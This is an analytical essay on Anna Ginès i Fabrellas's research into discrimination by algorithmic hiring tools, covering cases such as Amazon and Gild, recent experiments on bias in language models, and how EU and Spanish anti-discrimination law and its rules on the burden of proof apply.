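# Anna Ginès i Fabrellas on algorithmic hiring and discrimination in recruitment

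## Which hiring tools does Ginès study, and how do they come to discriminate?

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to advertise jobs, sort applications, score candidates or recommend whom to interview. It is a branch of people analytics, which uses data about people to predict their performance and make staffing decisions. The practice is now common. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, cite a count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that 90% of US employers screen applicants with AI. The main legal worry is algorithmic discrimination, which is unjustified unfavourable treatment by an algorithm or AI system on a legally protected ground, such as sex, race, age or disability.

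Anna Ginès i Fabrellas is an associate professor of labour law at Esade, part of Universitat Ramon Llull in Barcelona, where she also directs the Institute for Labor Studies. She led Esade's *LABORAlgorithm* project on automated decisions at work from 2019 to 2022. With Raquel Serrano Olivares of the University of Barcelona, she leads Esade's *DigitalWORK* project, which covers the digitalisation of work more broadly and runs until August 2027. She set out her views on biased algorithms in a 2022 book chapter on evidence from practice, a 2023 chapter on profiling and automated decisions, and two articles in 2024. "Algoritmos sesgados en el trabajo" ("Biased algorithms at work"), in the journal Trabajo y Derecho, deals with the legal treatment of bias in general. *Analítica de personas y discriminación algorítmica en procesos de selección y contratación* focuses on recruitment and appeared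 in *Normativa europea sobre inteligencia artificial*, a special issue of the journal Labos.

### Four ways to score a candidate

Employers want to know whether an applicant works hard, leads well, takes criticism and gets on with a team, but they can't observe any of this before hiring. They have a CV, an interview and perhaps a social media account. The tools Ginès i Fabrellas describes all use the available information to predict these traits, then rank applicants on the predictions.

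Her best-known example is HireVue, whose software evaluates the words candidates use in video interviews to measure their skills and compare them. It also analysed facial movements and tone of voice until the company dropped both. Ginès thinks no scientific evidence supported that practice, though she notes that the company never admitted this. She also reports a test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, in which interview software gave high marks to an answer that was just a random Wikipedia entry read out in a language the software did not support.

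In CV screening, the employer supplies the CVs of the people it regards as its "top performers". A machine-learning system finds the features these CVs share and looks for them in applicants' CVs. If many of the top performers went to one university, the system will favour applicants from that university, on the assumption that people with similar backgrounds will perform similarly.

Companies such as Pymetrics and Knack use computer games instead. In one Pymetrics game, the player earns money as a balloon inflates but loses it if the balloon bursts before they collect. Players gradually notice that blue balloons burst late and orange and yellow ones early, so the best strategy is to wait on the blue ones and collect quickly on the others. The game is meant to measure how fast someone learns, how they handle risk, how attentive they are and even how generous they are. The employer's best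 staff play the same games, and their results set the standard for candidates. As in CV screening, a good candidate is therefore one who resembles the people already there.

The last kind of tool scans social media. A company called DeepSense offered to go through applicants' accounts and predict their personality, behaviour and fit with the firm.

Employers claim two kinds of benefit for these tools. The first is that they save time and money, because a firm with thousands of applicants can let the software rank them and interview only those at the top. Ginès accepts this but adds that the same technology increases the number of applications a firm has to process. That looks even truer now than when she wrote it, since Stanford HAI reports that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, partly because AI tools make applying so easy.

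The other claimed benefit is objectivity. A recruiter may hold unconscious prejudices about sex, race or appearance, while a mathematical model supposedly assesses applicants on merit alone. Ginès rejects this claim outright. Fabris and colleagues are more cautious. They consider it an open question whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than low-tech alternatives, and which types could be. The comparison matters because field experiments with matched pairs of applicants have repeatedly found that human recruiters discriminate against women and non-white candidates. Ginès does not compare the tools with human recruiters. She gives three ways in which a tool that never mentions sex or race can still discriminate.

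### Bias in the variables

A hiring system discriminates most simply when it uses a protected characteristic to decide, either directly or through something closely related to it. Ginès i Fabrellas begins with job adverts on social networks. An employer may legitimately aim an advert at people with a certain qualification and, in her view, even at people who resemble an existing group. The problem arises when the employer defines the audience by a protected characteristic. She gives the example of T-Mobile, which she says showed a job advert on Facebook only to people aged 18 to 30. A US court dismissed the resulting lawsuit on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the practice was unlawful.

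In October 2026 Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reported that former employees of a start-up in Alsace, France, accuse it of developing recruitment software to exclude women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies it. If the accusation is true, this is a cruder kind of discrimination, built in deliberately rather than learned from data.

Most of her other examples under this heading are less direct. LinkedIn found that its system favoured men because it showed vacancies to the users most likely to apply, and men tend to search more aggressively and to apply even when they don't meet every requirement. Research on the games used to select candidates has found that performance differs by sex and age. Many of these games also measure reaction speed, so a candidate whose illness or disability slows their reactions will score badly even if the job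 doesn't require speed.

These cases do not fit neatly under "variables". Reaction time is a neutral measurement that happens to correlate with a protected characteristic, which is also how Ginès describes proxies. The boundary between variables and proxies is blurry. Ginès says that other authors classify the causes differently and that she chose her scheme because it suits legal analysis. In *Sesgos y discriminación algorítmica*, her slides for a trade union course, Ginès i Fabrellas (2024) adds a fourth cause, the discriminatory effects of a system's decisions. Her example is software that sets work schedules at short notice.

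Interview software raises the different problem of accuracy. A system that analyses speech or faces may mistake a non-native speaker's errors, or a cultural difference in expression, for a poor professional profile. In support, Ginès cites *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and quotes error rates for IBM's software of 34.7% for Black women and 0.8% for white men. The first figure is correct, but the second is for Face++, another of the three products in the study. IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%, so the gap was slightly wider than she reports.

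The bigger caveat is that Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software could label a photographed face as male or female, not interview scoring or hiring of any kind. They found that commercial face analysis could work far worse for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. That is a good reason to be suspicious of any hiring tool built on it, but it isn't evidence that HireVue's scores were biased. Part of this concern is also out of date, since HireVue gave up facial analysis and the EU now bans most emotion recognition at work.

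### Bias in the training data

Ginès calls biased training data the main cause of algorithmic discrimination and probably the hardest to tackle. Training data are the past examples from which a system learns the patterns it later applies to applicants. In hiring, these are usually records of real decisions, including discriminatory ones. If most of the people recorded as successful are men, the system can learn to prefer men without being told to, because it comes to treat traits common among them (a hobby, a turn of phrase, an uninterrupted career) as signs of success and traits rare among them as warnings. Ginès calls this representation bias, in which the features of the dominant group become the standard for everyone. She briefly mentions two variants, in which data collectors record some things inaccurately or a model lumps different groups together and describes none of them well.

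Ginès i Fabrellas uses Amazon as her example, but her account needs correcting. She says Amazon trained a model on its hires over the previous ten years, most of them men. According to her, the model rated men as a better fit for the company and automatically discarded CVs that contained the word "woman" or that it identified as coming from women. Two Esade summaries of her work for a general audience, *Algorithms and discrimination in the workplace* and *Algorithms are driving inequality, not eliminating it*, repeat the claim of automatic rejection.

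The news report she cites, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, 2018), is less dramatic. According to Dastin, the models learned from CVs submitted to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, and not from a list of the people it hired. The system gave lower scores to CVs that included the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and to graduates of two all-women's colleges, but it did not automatically reject them. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company edited the models to ignore those terms, but could not be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and eventually disbanded the team.

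The corrected version still supports her point about how hiring tools come to discriminate. A system trained mostly on men's CVs learned to give lower scores to CVs with signs that the applicant was a woman, although nobody programmed it to. But the case can't show that Amazon's software rejected women, and the difference between a lower score and automatic exclusion matters for the legal label she gives it.

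### Bias in the proxies

Every tool in this section relies on proxy variables, which are available facts that stand in for something the employer cannot observe. Using a proxy is not wrong in itself, but it causes harm when the proxy also correlates with a protected ground.

Distance from home to work is the clearest case. Employers want staff who will stay, since training a new person costs money, and people with long commutes are more likely to leave for a job closer to home. So a system that predicts how long someone will stay may well favour applicants who live nearby. But housing in the centre of many cities is expensive, and people who live on the outskirts are more often poor or migrants. Ginès i Fabrellas concludes that using a seemingly harmless variable can discriminate by income or racial origin. Fabris and colleagues independently reach much the same view, and add that past discrimination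 shaped where people live and where public transport runs.

The other example is Gild, a start-up that scored programmers out of 100, drawing on a database of more than six million, and sold the results to technology firms looking for talent. According to Esade, it used up to 300 variables, including contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub and the tone of people's tweets. In 2013 The Atlantic reported that Gild's model had found a correlation between coding skill and visits to a particular Japanese manga site. The company readily admitted that reading manga does not make anyone a better programmer, but the model still gave the correlation some weight.

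Ginès argues that this could disadvantage women, because manga often has highly sexual content that may not appeal to them. Her argument about a second variable is stronger. Gild rewarded "social capital", its term for how well integrated a programmer was in the online community, which it judged partly by how popular their answers were on programming forums. Women do more unpaid care work, so they have less time to answer questions there, and some of these communities have been hostile to them. Both arguments are plausible, but they are inferences, since she gives no figures on how women scored at Gild. The manga site was also only one of hundreds of variables, and its effect was small.

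### What newer experiments find

The company cases Ginès relies on date from 2013 to 2021, before employers could give a batch of CVs to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers have since tested such models, and their results only partly fit her account.

The closest fit is an experiment published in PNAS in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the researchers had six language models write 35,280 CVs across 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random, and then studied how models scored them. Men and women scored almost the same on average because women tended to score lower in some male-dominated jobs and higher in some female-dominated ones, and the two effects cancelled out.

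Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), puts the gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. That is small, but it can leave a candidate below the cut-off for a shortlist. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Telling the models to be neutral hardly helped, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

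Carrasco Farré compares the models to a mirror of the labour market, which is almost exactly Ginès's argument about training data. This remains an interpretation, because the experiment does not trace the bias to particular training examples, but the bias follows the existing division of jobs between men and women, as her theory would predict. The study also illustrates proxies. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify a CV's intended gender from the remaining text with 81% accuracy, so deleting the name and pronouns would do little to hide it.

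Other results are harder to reconcile with "reproduction". *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how fourteen language models treat matched applications from different groups, using more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 onwards showed either no gender gap or a preference for women, and either no racial gap or a preference for Black candidates, of between 0.37 and 3.01 points where it was significant. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites earlier work with similar results, including Rozado's test of 22 models on 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women.

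The direction of the bias flips from one generation of models to the next, which should not happen if models simply passed on the prejudices in their data. Perhaps developers overcorrected in later stages of training, but the paper shows only that the direction varies with a model's age, provider and size. A preference for women is still unequal treatment, and because the direction varies, one can't assume who the victim will be. The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model that prefers women on average could still mark them down in, say, construction.

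Laboratory tests also don't establish what happens in real recruitment. The study behind the Stanford HAI article followed 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's tool, which labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The researchers applied a US rule of thumb that flags a job when the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where the tool failed this test for their own group. The problem disappeared when the researchers pooled all the jobs, as it did in the PNAS experiment. This evidence is stronger than anything in Ginès's own list because it covers many real applicants. But the study recorded only outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether variables, training data or proxies produced them.

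### Is any of this new?

Ginès mostly does not see discrimination by hiring tools as new. "These are not new problems, but problems that have been amplified," she told Esade. Employers preferred men and people from certain neighbourhoods long before they had hiring software. In her slides, she lists what amplifies these problems. A biased system applies the same rule to everybody, whereas a biased manager is inconsistent and sees a limited number of candidates. Predictive models can infer private facts that an applicant never disclosed. Many firms also buy the same product off the shelf, so one flaw can harm a person's applications to several employers. The Stanford researchers report this last effect in their data, where the tool they studied shut out the same people wherever they applied.

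Algorithmic discrimination is also harder to notice. An applicant turned down by a rude interviewer may suspect prejudice, but has much less reason to when rejected by a program that its makers advertise as neutral and mathematical. Ginès i Fabrellas argues that this apparent objectivity weakens applicants' feeling of having been discriminated against.

One recent experiment suggests that "old" may be too strong. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, describes a hiring game that researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago gave to language models. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups, all equally likely to succeed at any job, and the player learned after each choice whether the hire had worked out. Earlier human players tended to generalise from bad luck, so after one doctor from a group failed, they avoided hiring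 another doctor from that group. The models were more likely than people to develop such biases. These biases cannot have come from historical prejudice against the groups in the training data, because the groups do not exist. Ginès's slides partly allow for this, since they mention "new" areas of discrimination as well as old ones, though she puts the word in quotation marks.

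## Does existing anti-discrimination law cover a biased hiring tool?

Ginès i Fabrellas argues that existing anti-discrimination law covers biased hiring tools and that judges need no new legal category for them. Under Spanish and EU law, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected ground such as sex, race or age. Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Ginès i Fabrellas expects most biased hiring tools to fall under indirect discrimination and some under direct.

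Fabregat Monfort (2024) argues in *Procesos de selección algorítmica y discriminación (I)* that an algorithm has no legal personality, and that the company chooses to use it and decides whom to hire. The legal limits on hiring decisions therefore apply whether or not software suggested the decision.

### The test for indirect discrimination

Ginès takes her test from article 6.2 of Spain's Organic Law 3/2007, on equality between women and men. The EU's 2006 Gender Equality Directive has almost the same wording, and two directives from 2000 apply it to racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Since the Organic Law covers only sex, a Spanish applicant complaining of disability discrimination, for example, would rely on Law 15/2022, the general equality statute.

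Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people. The employer can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are suitable and necessary. "Suitable" means that the criterion advances the aim, and "necessary" means that nothing less harmful would achieve it.

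Ginès applies this to a tool that marks down applicants with career breaks. The criterion is neutral, since anyone can have a gap in their CV, but it disadvantages people who stopped working because of illness or disability, or to look after children or relatives, and most carers are women. Ginès concludes that this is indirect discrimination. She is probably right about a tool that penalises every gap alike, but she doesn't work through the employer's defence. An employer might want staff with up-to-date skills, which is a legitimate aim, but a career break is a crude measure of that. A six-month break eight years ago has no bearing on what a nurse knows today, and the employer could test current knowledge instead, so the tool would probably fail the necessity test.

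Deliveroo used a similar rule in Italy, where its software allocated shifts to riders partly according to whether they had missed earlier ones, whatever the reason. In 2020, a court in Bologna found this neutral rule discriminatory because it took no account of justified absences, as Lousada Arochena (2024) recounts in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos discriminatorios*. The unions that sued had pointed to absences for strikes, illness and family care.

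Her other example is the reaction-speed game, a neutral measurement that disadvantages some ill or disabled candidates. If speed is irrelevant to the job, as Ginès assumes, the employer has no legitimate aim in testing it. A firm hiring racing drivers would have one, but would still have to show that the game measures the kind of speed a driver needs.

### Is a correlation enough to justify a proxy?

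Both examples are fairly easy to judge because the trait has little to do with the job. A proxy that does predict something the employer cares about is harder to judge. In her lecture slides *Equality, AI, Algorithms and Automated Decisions*, Ginès i Fabrellas (2025) lists "proxy variables or correlations identified by the algorithm" as a source of bias. This raises the question of whether an employer can justify a proxy merely by showing that it correlates with good performance. The slides for her trade union course leave the question open.

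Ginès's recruitment article partly addresses this question, using the example of distance from home. She accepts that an employer has a legitimate interest in hiring and training people who will stay, but does not say whether that interest would justify the disadvantage to poorer and migrant applicants.

Under the test, a correlation mainly helps to show that the means are suitable. The criterion would fail at once if people with long commutes were no more likely to leave, but even if they are more likely to leave, the employer still has to show that the criterion is necessary. Suppose 30 of every 100 distant hires leave within a year, compared with 25 of every 100 local ones. A firm that hires 100 local people instead of 100 distant applicants avoids only five departures, and 70 of the people it rejected would have stayed. It could have asked applicants about their plans, or offered later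 starts and days working from home. The employer should lose on numbers like these, but it might win if the gap were much larger and there were no workable alternative.

A correlation is an even weaker justification when the measure of performance is biased, because the employer would be using bias in that measure to justify bias in hiring. CV screening based on "top performers" is open to this objection.

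Lousada Arochena also thinks that a correlation may not be enough. He argues that an employer might trace an inference back to innocent data, but the result can still be discriminatory because AI systems do not distinguish correlation from causation. His example is Gild's link between coding skill and visits to a manga site. Distance is a better proxy than manga, since a long commute is an obvious reason someone might leave. Rivas Vallejo (2022) treats an algorithm's explainability as part of the objective justification that the employer owes, so on that view an employer who can show only a correlation has not yet met that requirement.

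Some scholars expect courts to be less strict. In *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?* (2022), Pablo Martínez-Ramil concludes from the case law of the EU Court of Justice that most discriminatory outputs of AI systems would meet the conditions for indirect discrimination but also those for justification. The test does not mention causation, but Christine Carter argues in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* (2024) that causation can work as a "quasi-defence", because the employer can attribute the outcome to justified factors unrelated to discrimination.

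An employer with enough data can nearly always find such factors. Lousada Arochena repeats an example from the labour lawyer Adrián Todolí Signes, in which economists funded by Uber explained why women drivers earned less than men. The women drove more slowly, worked fewer of the best-paid hours, and had less experience because they left the job sooner. Lousada replies that some of these factors may themselves reflect gender, which would rule them out as justifications.

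This is a serious problem for Ginès. If Martínez-Ramil is right, existing law covers most biased hiring tools but then excuses many of them.

### What changes if the discrimination is direct

Employers have much less room to defend direct discrimination. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth describes the scope for justification in her lecture slides as "very narrow" and limited to genuine occupational requirements. Fabregat Monfort quotes the Spanish version of this rule for sex, under which being a man or a woman must be an essential, determining and proportionate requirement of the job. An employer therefore cannot defend a rule against hiring women on the ground that women leave sooner, even if that prediction is accurate.

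EU law lets member states allow some direct differences of treatment by age if these serve a legitimate aim, such as employment policy. Article 4.2 of Spain's Law 15/2022 accepts any difference of treatment that is a suitable, necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Fabregat reads this as essentially extending the occupational exception to other grounds. Taken literally, article 4.2 would almost erase the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but national law may not give less protection than the EU directives require.

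Ginès considers it direct discrimination when an algorithm uses a prohibited variable to make a decision. Showing a job advert only to certain age groups is a clear case, because age is the criterion. The exception for age might still make such an advert lawful, but an employer's wish for young staff would hardly be enough.

Ginès i Fabrellas also calls Amazon's tool direct discrimination because, she says, it automatically discarded women. The tool only lowered scores, but that could still be direct discrimination, since the legal definition requires less favourable treatment, not rejection. A lower score is less favourable treatment if recruiters use it, and Amazon denied that they did. A bigger problem for her classification is that the tool reacted to proxies such as the word "women's", not to sex itself, so it depends on whether the law treats the use of such proxies as treatment based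 on sex.

### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

The EU Court of Justice has held that using a proxy can amount to direct discrimination if the proxy has an "inextricable" link to a protected ground. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, finds three versions of this test in the cases. The first covers a criterion that can affect only the protected group, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is pregnant. The second covers a criterion that affects everyone in the group, as in *Maruko*, where a pension scheme paid survivors' benefits only to spouses at a time when gay couples could not marry. The third and broadest covers a criterion that the group, or a clearly defined part of it, cannot meet, even if some people outside the group cannot meet it either.

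On this basis, Amazon's lower scores for graduates of women's colleges look like direct discrimination. Hardly any men attend such colleges, and as with pregnancy, it doesn't matter that most women are unaffected. Lower scores for CVs with the word "women's" are a less clear case, since a man who coaches a women's team might use it too. Parviainen reaches a similar conclusion about a tool that discards CVs with the word "maternity". Such a tool would reject a man who had worked on a maternity ward and miss many mothers. So Ginès's label of direct discrimination can still apply to at least part of what the Amazon tool did, though not for the reason she gives.

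It is uncertain how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected characteristic for its use to count as direct discrimination. Parviainen discusses a real CV-screening tool that favoured applicants who were named Jared or had played lacrosse at high school. She thinks the name is inextricably linked to sex because it excludes almost all women, but that lacrosse probably isn't because some women play it. Her conclusion about the name is debatable, since it also excludes nearly all men. Distance from home is almost certainly not linked closely enough to ethnic origin, because the Court has refused to treat even country of birth as inextricably linked to it, and an address reveals much less. The use of distance would therefore be assessed as indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify.

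Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth would apply direct discrimination more widely. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), which Ginès cites when discussing Amazon, they distinguish two forms, drawing mostly on UK cases. As Parviainen summarises them, inherent direct discrimination uses a proxy that matches the protected ground perfectly, while subjective direct discrimination occurs when the protected ground played a part, even unconsciously, in the mental or machine process behind the decision. They still consider the boundary unclear. Hilde Weerts and colleagues develop the idea of the inherently discriminatory proxy in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024). They point out that using an algorithm that relies on such a proxy will usually be unlawful in itself, because objective justification is generally not available as a defence.

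Parviainen finds some EU support for looking at the reasons behind a decision. In the *CHEZ* case, an electricity company had installed meters out of reach in mostly Roma districts. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined the decision. By analogy, a tool that preferred lacrosse players because men dominated its training data after years of unequal hiring might discriminate directly, even without proof that lacrosse was a near-perfect proxy for being male.

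Ginès considers biased training data the main cause of algorithmic discrimination, but says that the resulting discrimination is generally indirect. If Parviainen's reading is correct, many of those cases could be direct, and employers would lose the defence that Martínez-Ramil expects to succeed often. That would support Ginès's claim that existing law is enough but undermine her view of which part of it matters most. The reading is a stretch, however. As Parviainen acknowledges, it may go beyond the Court's requirement that the protected ground "determined" the decision, and employers may find it impossible to remove every trace of past inequality from real data.

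### The case for a new category

In her recruitment article, Ginès notes the disagreement of three Spanish labour lawyers who want to extend protection, Carmen Sáez Lara, Daniel Pérez del Prado and Todolí Signes, but does not answer it. Lousada Arochena, a law scholar at the University of A Coruña, sets out their positions. Sáez Lara questions the "easy" equation of algorithmic discrimination with indirect discrimination, because a court cannot examine a criterion or its justification if the code is unknown and the system's inferences cannot be explained. Pérez del Prado considers creating a special test for cases involving algorithms, or adapting the existing test by making proof easier or presuming discrimination almost automatically. Todolí Signes emphasises the unusual problems of evidence.

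Most of this is compatible with Ginès's view, since a rule still applies when a breach is hard to prove, and she also wants victims to have better access to evidence. But Lousada takes Sáez Lara's objection further. He argues that using AI to recruit is not in itself a "provision, criterion or practice" because it is just a lawful way of doing a task, like hiring through a consultancy. The real criterion is somewhere in the code, which an employer that rents the software may never see.

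Ginès's approach works well when the criterion is known, as with career breaks, but less well when a model combines thousands of signals. She could reply that putting every applicant through the same scoring tool is a practice in the ordinary sense, however the tool works. That seems a reasonable reading of the test, and she needs something like it for indirect discrimination to cover opaque systems.

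Lousada also raises intersectional discrimination, which is based on a combination of traits, such as being an older migrant woman. In his account, the legal concept requires prejudice against that specific combination, but an AI system can exclude such people without any prejudice. The concept of indirect discrimination is a poor substitute because the group may be too small for reliable statistics. Ginès's recruitment article does not offer a solution to this problem.

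His own solution depends on where the bias comes from. If it comes from the system's design, he thinks existing concepts are enough. If it comes from the data, he would combine them with the EU AI Act, which imposes transparency duties on high-risk systems, including recruitment tools. Under his proposal, a court should find discrimination and accept no justification when a tool has an adverse impact on a protected group and the Act's transparency requirements have not been met.

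Lousada presents this as an interpretation of existing law, but it comes close to a new category because it removes a defence that the equality directives expressly give employers. He also stresses that the AI Act regulates the market and leaves anti-discrimination law unchanged, which makes it hard to see why breaching the Act should deprive an employer of that defence. He seems aware that courts may not follow him, and asks whether legislators should clarify the law instead.

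## How can a rejected applicant prove discrimination by an algorithm?

Rejected applicants rarely have direct proof of discrimination, so Spanish and EU law divide the burden of proof between the applicant and the employer. Under article 181.2 of Spain's Law 36/2011, on procedure in the labour courts, the claimant first presents prima facie evidence ("indicios"), meaning facts that make discrimination plausible enough to require an answer from the employer. The employer must then prove that its measures had an objective and reasonable justification and were proportionate.

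The EU Court of Justice developed this rule in cases about equal pay. Ringelheim (2019) explains that the Court wanted to make protection against discrimination effective, because problems of proof kept defeating claims. In *Enderby* (1993), British speech therapists, who were mostly women, earned less than pharmacists, who were mostly men. The therapists could not prove that discrimination had caused the gap, but Salamon recounts that the Court still found a prima facie case.

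Mealha (2026) writes in *Proving discrimination* that a claimant must prove that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered less favourable treatment or effects, and that there is an apparent causal link between the two. A woman rejected by a scoring tool can easily prove the first, but the other two are much harder because she has seen only her own rejection.

### What the applicant cannot see

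Ginès i Fabrellas considers algorithmic opacity, the lack of information about how a system decides, the main obstacle to applying existing law. Business secrecy protects the software, and companies worry that applicants who understood it would game it. Some machine-learning models also have so many layers of calculation that nobody can fully explain their decisions. Applicants therefore usually can't find out which variables a tool used, which correlations it found or how its decisions affected different groups.

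An employer can count how many men and women passed, even though it may have no idea why a model gave someone 62 points out of 100. Ginès regards these effects as the most relevant evidence, especially when nobody can explain the model. At least for sex, the obstacle to getting this evidence is secrecy rather than technology. Evidence about ethnic origin or disability is harder to produce, because few employers are likely to know these details about everyone who applied.

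Applicants also need a reason to suspect discrimination, and a tool that looks neutral gives them none. Ljupcho Grozdanovski of the University of Liège argues in a 2025 article in the journal AI and Ethics that EU equality law assumes victims know they have been treated differently. That assumption was safe in *Feryn* (2008), where the employer was openly reluctant to recruit people of foreign origin. Grozdanovski contrasts that case with a hypothetical admissions system that seems to rely on grades but also uses home addresses, and so rejects people from racially mixed areas. A student rejected by this system would probably think their grades were the reason.

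### An invented example

Ginès most wants evidence showing the number of applications and of people admitted at each stage of a selection, broken down by sex. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 applications for a technical job, scores the CVs with an algorithm, and leaves interviews and offers to its staff.

| Stage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 |
| Passed the CV-scoring tool | 240 of 600 (40%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
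| Passed the interview | 60 of 240 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Received an offer | 12 of 60 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The final result, offers to 12 men and 5 women, looks unremarkable on its own because more men applied, and a gap of this size would often arise by chance even if the company treated everyone alike. The figures for each stage show that interviewers and managers passed men and women at identical rates, so the whole difference comes from the tool. Enough applicants went through the tool to make luck a poor explanation, since a gap as wide as the one at that stage would arise by chance only about once in a million selections.

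This is why Ginès asks for data on every stage. Statistics can't help applicants when too few people apply. If the company had received 15 applications, the same percentages would prove almost nothing.

### How large must the gap be?

Ginès cites *Kenny* (2013) for the use of statistics as prima facie evidence. In that case, Irish civil servants doing clerical work for the police compared their pay with that of police officers in clerical posts. According to Personnel Today's *Kenny and others v Minister for Justice, Equality and Law Reform*, once statistics show an appreciable pay difference between two jobs of equal value, one of them done mostly by women, the employer must justify the difference. The Court, as quoted in Peninsula's *women paid lower than men due to collective agreements*, requires valid statistics that cover enough people, appear significant and do not reflect "purely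 fortuitous or short-term phenomena".

*Kenny* was about pay, but in *Meister*, a recruitment case, the Court also accepted that national law may allow statistical proof. So there is little reason to think statistics would be inadmissible against a hiring tool.

EU case law sets no strict threshold for how large a statistical gap must be, although the EU Court does expect a substantial figure, according to *Role of statistics and other data*, a chapter of the Handbook on European non-discrimination law. National courts decide whether a gap is big enough. Mealha lists rulings that require a significant difference, but also *Seymour-Smith* (1999), under which a smaller difference can count if it persists. That case concerned a British rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy, and the Court did not think those figures alone showed a considerable difference.

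The gap in the invented example is wider than that. Women pass at 62.5% of the men's rate, which would also fail the 80% rule of thumb used in the United States. A Spanish court would probably ask the company for an explanation, and the applicant's case would be stronger if the same gap had appeared in several selections.

### Comparing errors among qualified applicants

The company will probably answer that more of the men were qualified. Pass rates can't show whether this is true, but error rates might. In her lecture slides, Ginès i Fabrellas asks which statistics could serve as prima facie evidence, and lists false positives and false negatives as well as the impact of decisions. In hiring, a false negative is a qualified applicant the tool rejects, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant it passes.

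Suppose that independent experts reread all 1,000 CVs and judge 300 of the men (50%) and 160 of the women (40%) to be qualified. This difference gives the company's argument some support. But the tool passed 210 of the 300 qualified men and only 80 of the 160 qualified women, so its false negative rate was 30% for men and 50% for women. It also passed 30 of the 300 unqualified men (10%) and 20 of the 240 unqualified women (about 8%).

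If the tool had passed qualified and unqualified women at the same rates as qualified and unqualified men, it would have passed 112 qualified women and 24 unqualified women, or 34% of all the women. Differences in qualifications, which the company offers as its explanation, therefore account for 6 points of the 15-point gap, and the tool's unequal errors account for the other 9.

Error rates are very good evidence, but an applicant will rarely have them. Calculating them requires knowing who was really qualified, including among the people the company rejected and never saw at work. If the company judges this by its own past ratings, any prejudice in those ratings will distort the result. It would make more sense to let the applicant rely on pass rates at the first step and leave the employer to bring up qualifications at the second.

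### Should biased training data be enough?

Ginès i Fabrellas's boldest proposal is that proving prohibited bias in the training data should be enough to shift the burden of proof. An applicant could show, for example, that the tool had learned from ten years of decisions that favoured men, without having to show that it passed fewer women. Ginès's reasons are that biased data are the most common cause of algorithmic discrimination and that research has found that models trained on such data can amplify the bias.

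One objection is that biased data need not lead to biased decisions, because developers can correct a model. A paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which Ginès cites on amplification, is about removing gender bias from the numerical representations of words that language software uses. In the experiments with newer language models, several models prefer women on average, although most of the models learned from text full of old stereotypes. A claimant who proved that the data were biased against women would therefore not even have proved which sex the tool disadvantages. However, Amazon edited its recruiting models and still could not be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in some other way.

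Ginès doesn't discuss corrected models, but her proposal allows for them. She stresses that biased data would serve only as prima facie evidence, which the employer could rebut under article 181.2. A company that had corrected its tool could produce the pass rates and show that women did as well as men. This seems fair to ask, since only the company has the figures. A company that bought a tool trained on biased records and never checked the results would struggle to rebut the evidence, but that seems fair too.

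A more serious problem is that the proposal could stop the first step from filtering out weak claims. Hiring records in any occupation dominated by one sex will be lopsided, and the text used to train a general-purpose language model certainly contains sexism. If either counts as bias, nearly every applicant who faces a hiring tool could pass the first step. Mealha quotes Advocate General Kokott's opinion in *Belov* (2012) that the rules must keep a fair balance between the parties, and that they modify the claimant's burden without removing it. Biased data also bear mainly on the causal link and do not show that the tool put anyone at a disadvantage.

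Courts may be reluctant to accept evidence this general. In *Muhammad v. Spain* (2022), a man who alleged racial profiling by the police submitted reports that such identity checks were widespread, and pointed out that the police had stopped nobody from the majority population on the same street around that time. Equinet's *Training materials Case summaries ECtHR and CJEU* (2022) reports that the European Court of Human Rights did not consider this enough for a prima facie case. That court applies a different treaty, and a tool's own training data are more closely connected to the individual decision than general reports about policing are. Still, the ruling is a bad sign for claimants who can prove little more than a background pattern.

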